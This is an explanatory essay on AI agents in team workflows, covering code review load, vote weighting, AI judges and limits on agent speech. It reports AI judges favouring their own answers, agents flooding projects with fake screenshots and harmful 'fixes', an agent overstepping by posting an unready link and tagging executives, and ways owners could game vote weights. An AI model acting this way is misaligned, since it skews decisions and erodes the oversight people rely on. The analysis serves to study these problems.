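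Crowding may also change who contributes. Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) found that people whose ideas don't match what an organisation usually selects tend to stop submitting. The study covered 1.44 million ideas, according to ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024). If Lena is overloaded and keeps choosing familiar ideas, Omar may stop proposing unusual ones, while the agents keep posting regardless of what she chooses. The human share of the pool would then shrink further, even if the agents posted no more than before.

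*When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports that contest participation rose sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, and the job site Freelancer after ChatGPT appeared. It proposes a preliminary selection so that organisers don't have to evaluate every entry in full. A platform could also cap how much each member may submit.

### Review queues

Code review is the best-documented case of people having to judge more than they can read, but a bad option does more harm there than in choosing an idea. Lena builds only one idea, so a brilliant one makes up for 99 poor ones, and more variety helps her. A reviewer accepts most of what arrives, and one bad change can break the product however good the others are, so a longer queue mainly creates more chances to let something harmful through.

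*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The company reached roughly double in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

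| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment in the review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still left written comments on only about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is clear evidence that reviewers don't give more careful attention when they have more to review. A team can keep requiring a person to approve every merge, as Cognition does, while that approval becomes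 a much weaker sign of careful review.

The rise in output seems to be real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. How much of the rise AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. He et al. estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, the full rise.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The missing human comments may rarely have prevented serious mistakes, or the automated reviewers may have caught those mistakes instead.

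But even if the share of pull requests that are reversed stays flat, a much larger total means more reversals. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Counting reversals also misses problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody on the team understands. And if fewer people read the code, fewer can notice that something needs reversing. He and colleagues accept that their measures can't rule out such problems.

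Reviewers' attention was the bottleneck at this company, which mostly reduced the load on them by leaving more of the review to software. Some delay remained. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting. The company had no limits on AI spending and many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

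Developers disagree about whether to bypass human review or protect it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees review as the bottleneck in development and another that wants people accountable at every step. At one extreme, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." According to the study, the growing queue of code awaiting review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, as happened at He and colleagues' company.

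Volunteer projects have fewer options, because they can't choose who sends them code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares AI-generated contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that it can't serve real visitors. Open-source maintainers described plausible-looking contributions, some with AI-generated screenshots of features that don't exist, from people who never came back. One described a nonsense bug report followed by an AI-written "fix" that deleted large blocks of working code. These accounts don't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that the company's queue did less harm because its contributors were employees who had to live with the result.

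### From code to finished software

A change that passes review may still go unused. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked output through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

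The same pattern appears for a single kind of tool. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. He and colleagues found that pull requests doubled, but these come between changing code and releasing it, so the amount of finished software may have risen much less.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak-link" model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and extra output from one stage is a poor substitute for effort at the next. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor *G*:

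G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The weights reflect how much each ingredient matters. The exponent of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value near zero means the two ingredients are needed in almost fixed proportions. Early autocomplete tools raised lines of code by 228%, so *A* is 3.28. The formula gives a *G* of 1.54, or 54% more files changed, close to the 51% that Demirer and colleagues observed. Applying it four more times, through commits, pull requests and projects, gives 9% more releases, compared with the 10% observed.

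Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59% in this model, because *A*⁻³ falls to zero and leaves 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. The good fit is less impressive than it looks, since Demirer and colleagues chose the weights and the exponent to match these same results. The model also underpredicts the gain from agents, probably because they help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, as well as writing code. The limit could therefore rise as agents take over more of the work.

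On this evidence, every stage that still needs people holds back some of the gain, including review, testing, deciding what to release and finding users. Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

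Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people never found them. Better agents could fix poor quality, but they would help much less if people never found the apps, because the app store's users, like Lena, can open only so many.

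## When agents also do the rating

Lena has narrowed the 100 ideas to two, A and B, and asks everyone in the channel to rate both out of 10. Ruth, Omar and Lena each give A an 8 and B a 5. The team's nine agents, which all run on the same model, each give A a 5 and B a 7.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three people | 8 | 5 |
| Each of the nine agents | 5 | 7 |
| Pooled score, all 12 ratings | 5.75 | 6.50 |
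| Average with the agents as one contributor | 7.25 | 5.50 |

The pooled score is (3 × 8 + 9 × 5) ÷ 12 = 5.75 for A and (3 × 5 + 9 × 7) ÷ 12 = 6.50 for B, so B wins although every person preferred A. If the nine agents count as one contributor, A gets (3 × 8 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7.25 and B gets (3 × 5 + 7) ÷ 4 = 5.50, so A wins.

Five of the nine agents would be enough to change the result, because the three people together put A ahead by 9 points and each agent takes 2 points off that lead. The agents could still be right that B is better. How much their ratings should count depends on how much evidence nine matching ratings provide.

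### What nine similar ratings are worth

Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent raters. The effective number of ratings measures how much less. Suppose each rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two ratings have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* ratings then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. For *m* independent ratings, it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives:

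effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The agents' nine ratings count as nine independent ratings if they are uncorrelated, and as one if their correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.8, they count as 9 ÷ 7.4, or about 1.2. If the agents get that much weight in total, A scores 7.13 and B scores 5.58, close to the result with the agents as one contributor.

Adding more agents would hardly change this. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here, and B needs the agents to have a combined weight of more than 4.5 to win. Nine agents would have that much only if their errors had a correlation below 0.125. (People who have discussed the ideas share some errors too, so a strict calculation would also discount their ratings.)

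*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with similar individual error rates.

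Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different families. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, but Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from a large pool, which could miss a tendency for some people to make the same mistakes. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

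To use the formula, a team has to estimate the correlation between the raters' errors, which isn't the same as the correlation between their ratings. Two excellent raters will agree most of the time because both are usually right. To separate shared skill from shared mistakes, the team needs past cases where it knows the right answer.

### Five ways to weight the votes

Each of these rules would give a different weight to the agents in Lena's vote.

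| Rule | Result in the example | What the team has to know | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | B wins, 6.50 to 5.75 | Which ratings come from the same account | Register more agents |
| One vote per principal | Depends on how each person's vote combines with their agents' | Who runs each agent | Register agents under colleagues' or invented names |
| Weight by correlation | A wins, 7.13 to 5.58 | How often the raters make the same errors | Add random noise so that copies look independent |
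| Weight by past accuracy | B wins only if the agents are much more accurate than the people | How earlier ratings turned out | Rate only easy cases, or keep only the accounts with lucky records |
| Human-only final vote | A wins, 8 to 5 | Which voters are people | Have an agent choose a person's vote |

Limiting each member to one vote per idea prevents repeat ratings, but nine agents can still cast nine votes. Giving each principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) one vote removes the benefit of registering more agents, as long as the team knows who runs them. The team also needs a rule for combining a person's rating with those of their agents. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena run three agents each, and each principal's vote is the average of all four ratings. Every principal then gives A 5.75 and B 6.50, the same as the pooled result. To avoid this, a person's own rating has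 to override their agents' ratings, or at least count for much more.

Weighting by correlation can give more weight to less accurate ratings. If the agents' owner added random noise with three times the variance of their original errors, the measured correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The nine agents would then count as about 3.5 ratings instead of 1.2, even though each had become less accurate. Weighting by accuracy as well would help correct this.

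An owner with enough agent accounts can easily fake a record of accuracy. An agent that guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. With 20 such agents, there is about a 68% chance that at least one will do so, and the owner can retire the others. The team could prevent this by combining the records of all agents with the same owner, including the retired ones.

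In Kohli's tests, weighting the nine judges' votes did little to overcome their shared errors. Weighting by accuracy raised the majority's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting by correlation helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

A human-only vote is the simplest rule, but agents can still influence it. Omar can ask his agent which idea to choose and submit its answer as his own. He may also see nine agents recommend B before he votes. Asking people to vote before they see the agents' ratings would prevent the second problem, but they would vote without any useful information in those ratings.

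### Copies of options and copies of voters

Agents can distort a vote by adding ratings or similar options. Voting theorists have studied the two problems separately, because a rule that solves one may not help with the other.

In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) describes running for class treasurer at age 12. His opponent was a girl named Michelle, so he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes, to 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won a two-way race 23 to 13.

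Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone doesn't change whether a member of the set wins or whether any particular outsider wins. Choosing the candidate with the most first-choice votes fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes.

Other rules fail in the opposite direction and reward whoever adds a copy. Suppose five people rank two ideas, and three prefer A while two prefer B. Under the Borda rule, an idea gets one point for each idea ranked below it, so A wins 3 to 2. An agent then submits B2, a reworded version of B that everyone ranks just below the original:

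| Ranking | Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, B2, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Tideman shows that the alternative vote avoids this. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice. He also proposes "ranked pairs", which compares candidates two at a time and builds a ranking from the results, starting with the largest majorities and skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking method that makes the rule fully independent of clones. Average ratings out of 10 also avoid the problem if people judge each idea separately, because adding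 B2 doesn't change A's average.

None of these rules would help Lena with her nine agents, because they add voters rather than options. Theorists call a rule "false-name-proof" if a voter can't gain by casting duplicate votes under several identities. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) also discusses a stronger version, in which a voter can't gain even if the votes differ from each other. If voters can have any preferences, the only rules that meet the stronger standard produce the same outcome regardless of the votes.

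More useful rules exist when preferences are restricted, but they are crude. In one setting, where voters choose any number of items from a list, the rules that resist false names and dishonest votes accept an item either if one voter chooses it or only if every voter does. Suppose Ruth wants a dark mode in the next version, and Omar and Lena don't. If one vote is enough, Ruth gets it without any agents. If the vote has to be unanimous, Omar can block it however many agents Ruth registers. Under majority rule, Ruth loses 2 to 1 on her own but wins 3 to 2 if she registers two agents that vote with her. A team that wants majority rule therefore has to control who can vote.

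### What AI judges prefer

If agents wrote idea B, their ratings call for extra caution because AI judges may prefer work that AI helped to produce.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 35 student teams. Each team wrote a one-page research proposal and revised it a week later, giving 70 proposals in all. Some teams worked with AI and others only with people. Human reviewers and GPT-4.1 scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on the same criteria, such as novelty and feasibility.

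| | Teams with AI | Teams without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from GPT-4.1 | 3.90 | 3.76 |
| Average score from people | 3.605 | 3.605 |
| Proposals GPT-4.1 rated 4 or more overall | 94.4% | 76.5% |
| Proposals people rated 4 or more overall | 27.8% | 20.6% |

GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher than the others, while the human reviewers saw no difference. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers differed most on how broadly an idea would apply, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher and the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

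The evidence that GPT-4.1 and people differed is only suggestive. When the analysis used one average per proposal, the difference between their preferences was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). That test also treated a team's two versions as separate proposals, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Both kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have scored some of the topics higher than people did. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues had scores from four models but reported this comparison only for GPT-4.1.

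GPT-4.1's scores were on average 0.48 points from the human panel's average, compared with 0.57 for the typical individual reviewer. But it chose the panel's favourite proposal for only 55% of the questions, while individual reviewers, whose own rankings were part of the panel average, did so for 70%. A team that picks one idea should therefore check whether an agent ranks ideas as people do, as well as whether its scores are close to theirs.

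Newer models clearly favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The study compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers.

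All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

Hiding the authors' names would not have helped here, since the bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see the names. Ansari and colleagues think that models respond to features such as style or formatting instead. A doubling in answer length was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

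Using a different model from the same family doesn't fully remove the bias. In *Who Judges Matters* by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), judges from four families of older open-weight models compared pairs of answers written by other models. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, which may explain much of the preference. Changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the results compared with a panel balanced across the four families.

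### Community Notes

In Community Notes, a large system in use on the social network X, AI writes much of the content but people do all the rating. Volunteers can propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X has allowed AI note writers since September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number, and the account can't already belong to a Community Notes contributor. The software connection described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) lets these writers find posts, test a draft, submit or delete a note, and see how people have rated their notes, but it doesn't let them submit ratings.

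A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. These cover working links, abusive language and whether the notes address the post without adding opinion. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes that count. A hit rate of 10% generally allows up to 50 notes a day, and 20% allows up to 500. Registering a new account therefore doesn't immediately give its owner a large quota.

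The scoring system is meant to stop a large group from winning by numbers alone. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, as R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains, and looks for notes that people on both sides rate well. In a simplified form, the model is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

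The last term accounts for support from raters who share the note's viewpoint. The helpfulness term measures the remaining support, and a note can appear publicly only if this term is high.

Suppose eight people on one side and four on the other rate two notes. All eight like the first note, but none of the four do. Five of the eight and three of the four like the second note. Each note therefore has eight supporters out of 12. If the two sides' viewpoints are equally far from zero, the helpfulness term roughly follows the midpoint between each side's approval rate, which is 50% for the first note and 69% for the second.

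Adding nine agents that agree with the larger side would raise the first note's overall support from 67% to 81% but leave the midpoint at 50%. But if agents could rate, their owner might train some of them to vote like the other side for a while and then have all of them support the same note. Keeping agents out of the rating makes this harder, although a volunteer could still ask a chatbot how to vote. A small team couldn't easily copy the method, because three people's ratings aren't enough to estimate viewpoints. On X, a note generally needs at least ten ratings before it can appear.

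The share of notes written by AI has grown quickly. R Street, a US think tank, counted 31,464 notes by AI writers between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. In June 2026, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, so they took up relatively little of the volunteers' time. This is partly because the system chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings.

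Evidence on whether AI writes better notes is mixed. R Street found that people rated 18.0% of AI notes helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and found that 13.07% of its notes were rated helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes, though fewer of its notes were rated unhelpful. The AI notes came later and received fewer ratings, so the two are hard to compare. AI writers also differ in quality and in the posts they choose, so neither result applies to all of them.

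Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a small group of bot owners now has too much power over a project meant to involve ordinary users. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. X can't use those accounts to vote for its notes, but it strongly influences what volunteers get to vote on. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with the AI's note. Some may also have decided that writing another wasn't worth the effort.

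### When an agent deserves more weight

The main argument against limiting agents' votes is that some agents may be more accurate than people. If an agent is good at predicting which features customers will use, ignoring it could lead Lena to build the wrong one. Kohli's results give this argument some support. On one dataset, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel of nine 77.7%, so relying on the best model alone would have worked better than giving each model one vote. But Kohli needed the correct answers to know which model was best.

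In Lena's vote, the agents would have to be much more accurate than the people to change the result. A standard way to combine ratings is to weight each one in inverse proportion to its error variance. With a correlation of 0.8, the nine agents start with a combined weight of 1.2 and need more than 4.5 for B to win. Their error variance would therefore have to be about 3.7 times smaller than the people's, making their typical errors about half the size.

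To show this, the team would need to compare past ratings with what happened afterwards, such as how many customers used a feature. Agreement with human ratings isn't enough, because an agent can't look more accurate than people if human ratings are the standard. The test would also have to include ideas from people and from several models, since an agent could do well overall and still favour its own model's ideas. A major model update would require at least some new testing.

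Most small teams would struggle to collect enough cases. If an agent is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, a study would need about 290 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though it might need fewer if both judged the same cases. A team that builds one feature a month would take decades to collect that many. Software that predicts whether a code change will fail its tests could collect them in weeks, so giving agents extra weight is much easier to justify there.

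Accuracy also matters only for the parts of a decision that can be right or wrong. Lena's vote combines a prediction about customers with a choice about what the team wants to build over the next three months. She could ask the agents to forecast how many customers would use each feature, check those forecasts later, and leave the choice to the people who have to do the work.

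## Limits on when and how much agents may speak

Lena's trouble with crowded idea pools and lopsided votes began because the agents posted so much. A team can directly limit how much agents post, but each kind of limit leaves some other behavior unrestricted.

| What the limit restricts | A rule for Ruth's agent | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most four messages a day | Longer messages, more agents |
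| Length | At most 80 words a day | When the words arrive, more agents |
| Timing | Post only after a pause, or when somebody asks | How long each message is |
| Place | Post only in a separate thread or room | Influence through the people who read it there |
| Role | Summarise and ask questions, but don't argue for a date | Which points the agent repeats |

### What a quota would do to the release channel

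In the release channel, the agent wrote 12 messages and 960 words, while the three people together wrote 12 messages and 240 words. The team could cap the agent at four messages, which would reduce its share of messages to a quarter, an equal share for one of four participants.

| Rule | Agents' turn share | Agents' word share |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 80% |
| Four messages of the usual 80 words | 25% | 57% |
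| Four messages of 240 words | 25% | 80% |
| One message of 80 words | 8% | 25% |
| Four messages of 80 words for each of three agents | 50% | 80% |

If the agent packs everything it would have said into four long messages, its share of the words stays the same and people have just as much to read, though four interruptions are probably still better than twelve.

A cap per agent also fails, because the total still grows with the number of agents. If Ruth, Omar and Lena each run an agent, and each agent uses its full allowance, the three together write as much as Ruth's agent did without a limit. The cap has to cover all the agents in the channel or, as with votes, all those with the same principal.

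A speaking budget of 80 words, the average each person wrote, reduces the agent's share of the words to a quarter. Anthis and colleagues suggested such budgets but haven't tested them. Trials with live groups have mostly restricted when agents speak rather than how much they say, so we can only guess how agents would use a budget or how people would react to one.

Any cap can also block useful messages. Eight of the agent's 12 messages were progress notes. If it uses its four allowed messages on those by noon, it can't report a failed test at 4 p.m. The team could exempt failures and answers to direct questions, though an agent's owner could then label everything a failure. It would be simpler to have the agent keep a single progress note and edit it, which alone would cut its messages from 12 to five.

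A brainstorming study gives some idea of what a group might lose by capping how much an agent speaks. *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent* (Muller, Houde and colleagues, 2024) put an agent called Koala into Slack channels with six groups of three colleagues. Koala ran on Llama 2, now a very old model. Each group had one session without Koala, one in which it spoke only when asked, and one in which it could also speak unprompted. At the end of every session, the group picked three final ideas.

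Koala proposed 124 of the 171 ideas in its sessions, or 73%. Muller and colleagues report that nobody, including Koala, discussed 84 of them. They also report that only 82 ideas in total got no further attention from anyone, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. A third of the 36 final ideas came from Koala. Groups chose about one in ten of Koala's ideas and about half of the people's.

If the researchers had capped Koala at 16 ideas, roughly the average for one person's seat across the sessions, a random 16 would have included only one or two of the 12 that people chose. The groups would have picked other ideas instead, so their final lists might not have been much worse. An agent that could tell its good ideas from its bad ones would also lose fewer good ideas under a cap, but Koala showed little sign of this ability. It supported more ideas that people rejected than ideas they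 chose, although there were also more rejected ideas to support.

Every participant preferred the sessions with Koala. But *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites other research on Koala in which people disliked the agent dominating the discussion, and the amount of initiative they wanted from it varied with the group and the task. A single cap on how much agents may speak would therefore suit many channels poorly.

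### Caps on code submissions

Open-source projects could cap how many pull requests each account can have open. This would stop a single agent from flooding a project, but even a limit of one would let through the contributors that maintainers complained about, who each sent one plausible-looking change and never came back.

The quota for AI writers on Community Notes works better for new accounts because each writer has to earn its allowance. A software project could similarly limit newcomers to one open pull request and raise the limit as maintainers accept their changes. Someone would still have to read each newcomer's first attempt, and human newcomers would face the same limit. The project would also need a way to stop people from registering many accounts.

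### Waiting for a turn

The simplest timing rule is that an agent speaks only when somebody addresses it. Guru's *tune how your slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel* describes how administrators can set the company's Slack agent, in each channel, to respond to all messages or only to mentions, and to answer people, bots or both. If agents in the same channel are allowed to answer bots, they could keep answering each other.

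A group may lose little if an agent speaks only when asked. Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, had pairs of people work through an escape room with a humanoid robot. The reactive version of the robot responded only when addressed, while the proactive version also joined in unasked. The proactive robot interacted with people much more often, yet pairs with the reactive robot had the higher success rate (92.86%). Vitry and colleagues report that difference only descriptively, so it doesn't show that silence helped. A drawback of the rule is that people can't ask about a problem they don't know they have.

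Some designs let the agent speak without being asked, but only at fixed intervals. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had an agent post a counterargument after every eight turns. They chose eight so that each of the four people in a group could speak about twice between counterarguments. The agent therefore posts about one message in nine (11%), a little over half of the 20% it would post if all five participants contributed equally.

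When an agent posts at fixed time intervals, its share of the messages grows as the group gets quieter. In Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues' *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), the agent posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The timed posts alone come to six or seven messages in ten minutes, whether people have written ten or a hundred.

A gentler option is to warn whoever is talking too much. Hogan (2021), in *Diplomat*, tried an agent that warned anyone who had written more than half of the messages in a run of eight or more. Ruth's agent wrote exactly half of the messages over the whole afternoon, so it would not have been warned. Three agents that each wrote a quarter of the messages would not be warned either, even though people would have written only the remaining quarter.

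### Judging whether a remark is worth making

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, unlike these rules, takes into account what the agent has to say. After each new message, or after ten seconds of silence, the agent privately drafts several possible remarks and scores how strong the case is for saying each one.

The criteria came from 24 people who chatted on Slack in groups of three, then reviewed the conversation and explained why they had spoken or held back. Relevance came up most often, 77 times. People also considered whether they were filling a gap in what the group knew, whether someone had already made the point, and whether others had had a chance to speak.

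To score a remark, a language model gives reasons for and against it and then rates it from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues found that asking for both sides made the ratings less inflated. The system weights each possible rating by the probability the model assigns to it, and then raises the result by 2% for every step since the agent last spoke:

score = (sum of probability × rating) × 1.02^(steps since the agent last spoke)

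Suppose Ruth's agent could mention a test result, and the model gives a 30% probability to a rating of 3, 50% to a 4 and 20% to a 5. The weighted average is 0.9 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.9. The agent would speak under Liu and colleagues' "active contributor" setting, which has a threshold of 3.59, but stay silent under their "selective participant" setting, which has a threshold of 4.09. After three steps of silence, the same remark would score 4.14, so the agent would speak under either setting.

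The bonus for silence suits the chat companion Liu and colleagues had in mind, which is supposed to feel like one of the group. A team that wants its agents to say less should remove the bonus, because it lets an agent's silence alone make a remark count as worth saying.

Ten people compared 50 pairs of simulated conversations, and 82% of the time they preferred this system to one that predicted who would speak next. All the speakers were AI and the talk was social, so the result shows that the turn-taking looked natural but not that it would help a team. In a very small test on Slack, six pairs of people chatted with the agent at three levels of talkativeness and liked it overall.

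Newer models still speak too soon. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 text conversations in groups of two to four people. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an agent could usefully have added, and marked the best moment to post each one and the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable. Fifteen models then went through the conversations turn by turn, without seeing what came next, and decided when to post.

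The models picked a moment that at least one participant considered ideal only 19.0% of the time. They posted too early for every participant in 46.4% of cases and too late for every participant in only 1.0%. Letting them see the next five turns raised the 19.0% figure only to 22.4%. When the models explained a decision to post, they cited only the message's relevance in 92.8% of their explanations and considered waiting in 0.14%.

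Choosing the right moment for a message is hard for people too. Outsiders found an ideal moment 23.7% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Participants agreed on a single best turn for only 30% of the messages, although for 77% at least one turn was acceptable to all of them.

Better timing wouldn't do much to reduce how much agents write. The messages people wrote for the agent had a median length of 67 words, compared with 10 for an ordinary turn in their chats. Wang and colleagues tested when to post a message that was probably useful, which is easier than deciding whether to post at all. In just 44 of 1,091 judgements, participants said that a message shouldn't appear anywhere.

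*ProACT* (2026) compares an ordinary chat agent with one that first considers whether the group needs help. On examples labelled as calling for silence, the ordinary agent replied every time, and 34.8% of its replies counted as inappropriate. Nearly two thirds were apparently acceptable, so the line between a useful remark and an unnecessary one can't be very sharp. On examples where help was due, the second agent spoke less often than the ordinary one, but its replies scored higher for quality (3.99 against 3.49).

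A system that judges remarks one at a time can still let too many through, and three agents running on one model may all decide that the same point is worth making. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) adds a test of group etiquette to the test of whether the information would help. A team could also cap the number of remarks, so that an agent has to choose its best ones instead of making every one that passes.

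### Five months with a proactive agent

Most research on agents in groups covers short sessions with a narrow task, according to *Group Conversational Agents*, a review of 53 studies. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) instead covers ordinary work, in which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used "Team Agent" in their chats, documents and bug trackers over five months. The researchers and the agent's developers work for the same company, and the paper lists all of them at Google or Google DeepMind.

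The agent wrote over 11,000 of the more than 41,000 turns, or roughly 27%, a smaller share than Ruth's agent had. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams and deliberately included both fans and critics, so the interviews show what people objected to but not how common each objection was.

Many of the complaints were about single actions rather than volume:

- It flagged differences between old and new versions of documents as errors, and developers lost a morning to the resulting comments.
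- It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.
- It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.
- It posted a link to a poster that its author wasn't ready to show anyone.
- It interrupted lively debates to suggest a meeting, which left people having to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had wanted.

A quota would count the poster link as one message, the same as a harmless progress note.

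The agent could also put people off replying. One participant described a "bystander effect", in which a colleague asks for help, the agent reacts, and everyone else assumes that somebody is dealing with it. A single short reply or emoji from the agent can cause this. Other participants moved sensitive conversations to private chats without the agent, and one suspected that the team had begun using its main chat less. If a team doesn't limit where an agent can go, people may move their conversations elsewhere.

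The agent also helped. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, persuaded two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel to move to a thread, and uncovered a bug using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. Under a rule that it speak only when asked, it would still have found the document, because someone had asked for it, but it probably would not have done the other two things.

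Several participants wanted the agent to start with requests and simple tasks, and to gain more freedom as it proved reliable. One, who felt the agent had been forced on the team, said of it, "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited." Qadri and colleagues recommend this gradual approach but didn't test it. One difficulty, which another participant noticed, is that the agent could be excellent at debugging and still get every social norm wrong. Good debugging would therefore justify letting it file more bugs, but not letting it interrupt more debates.

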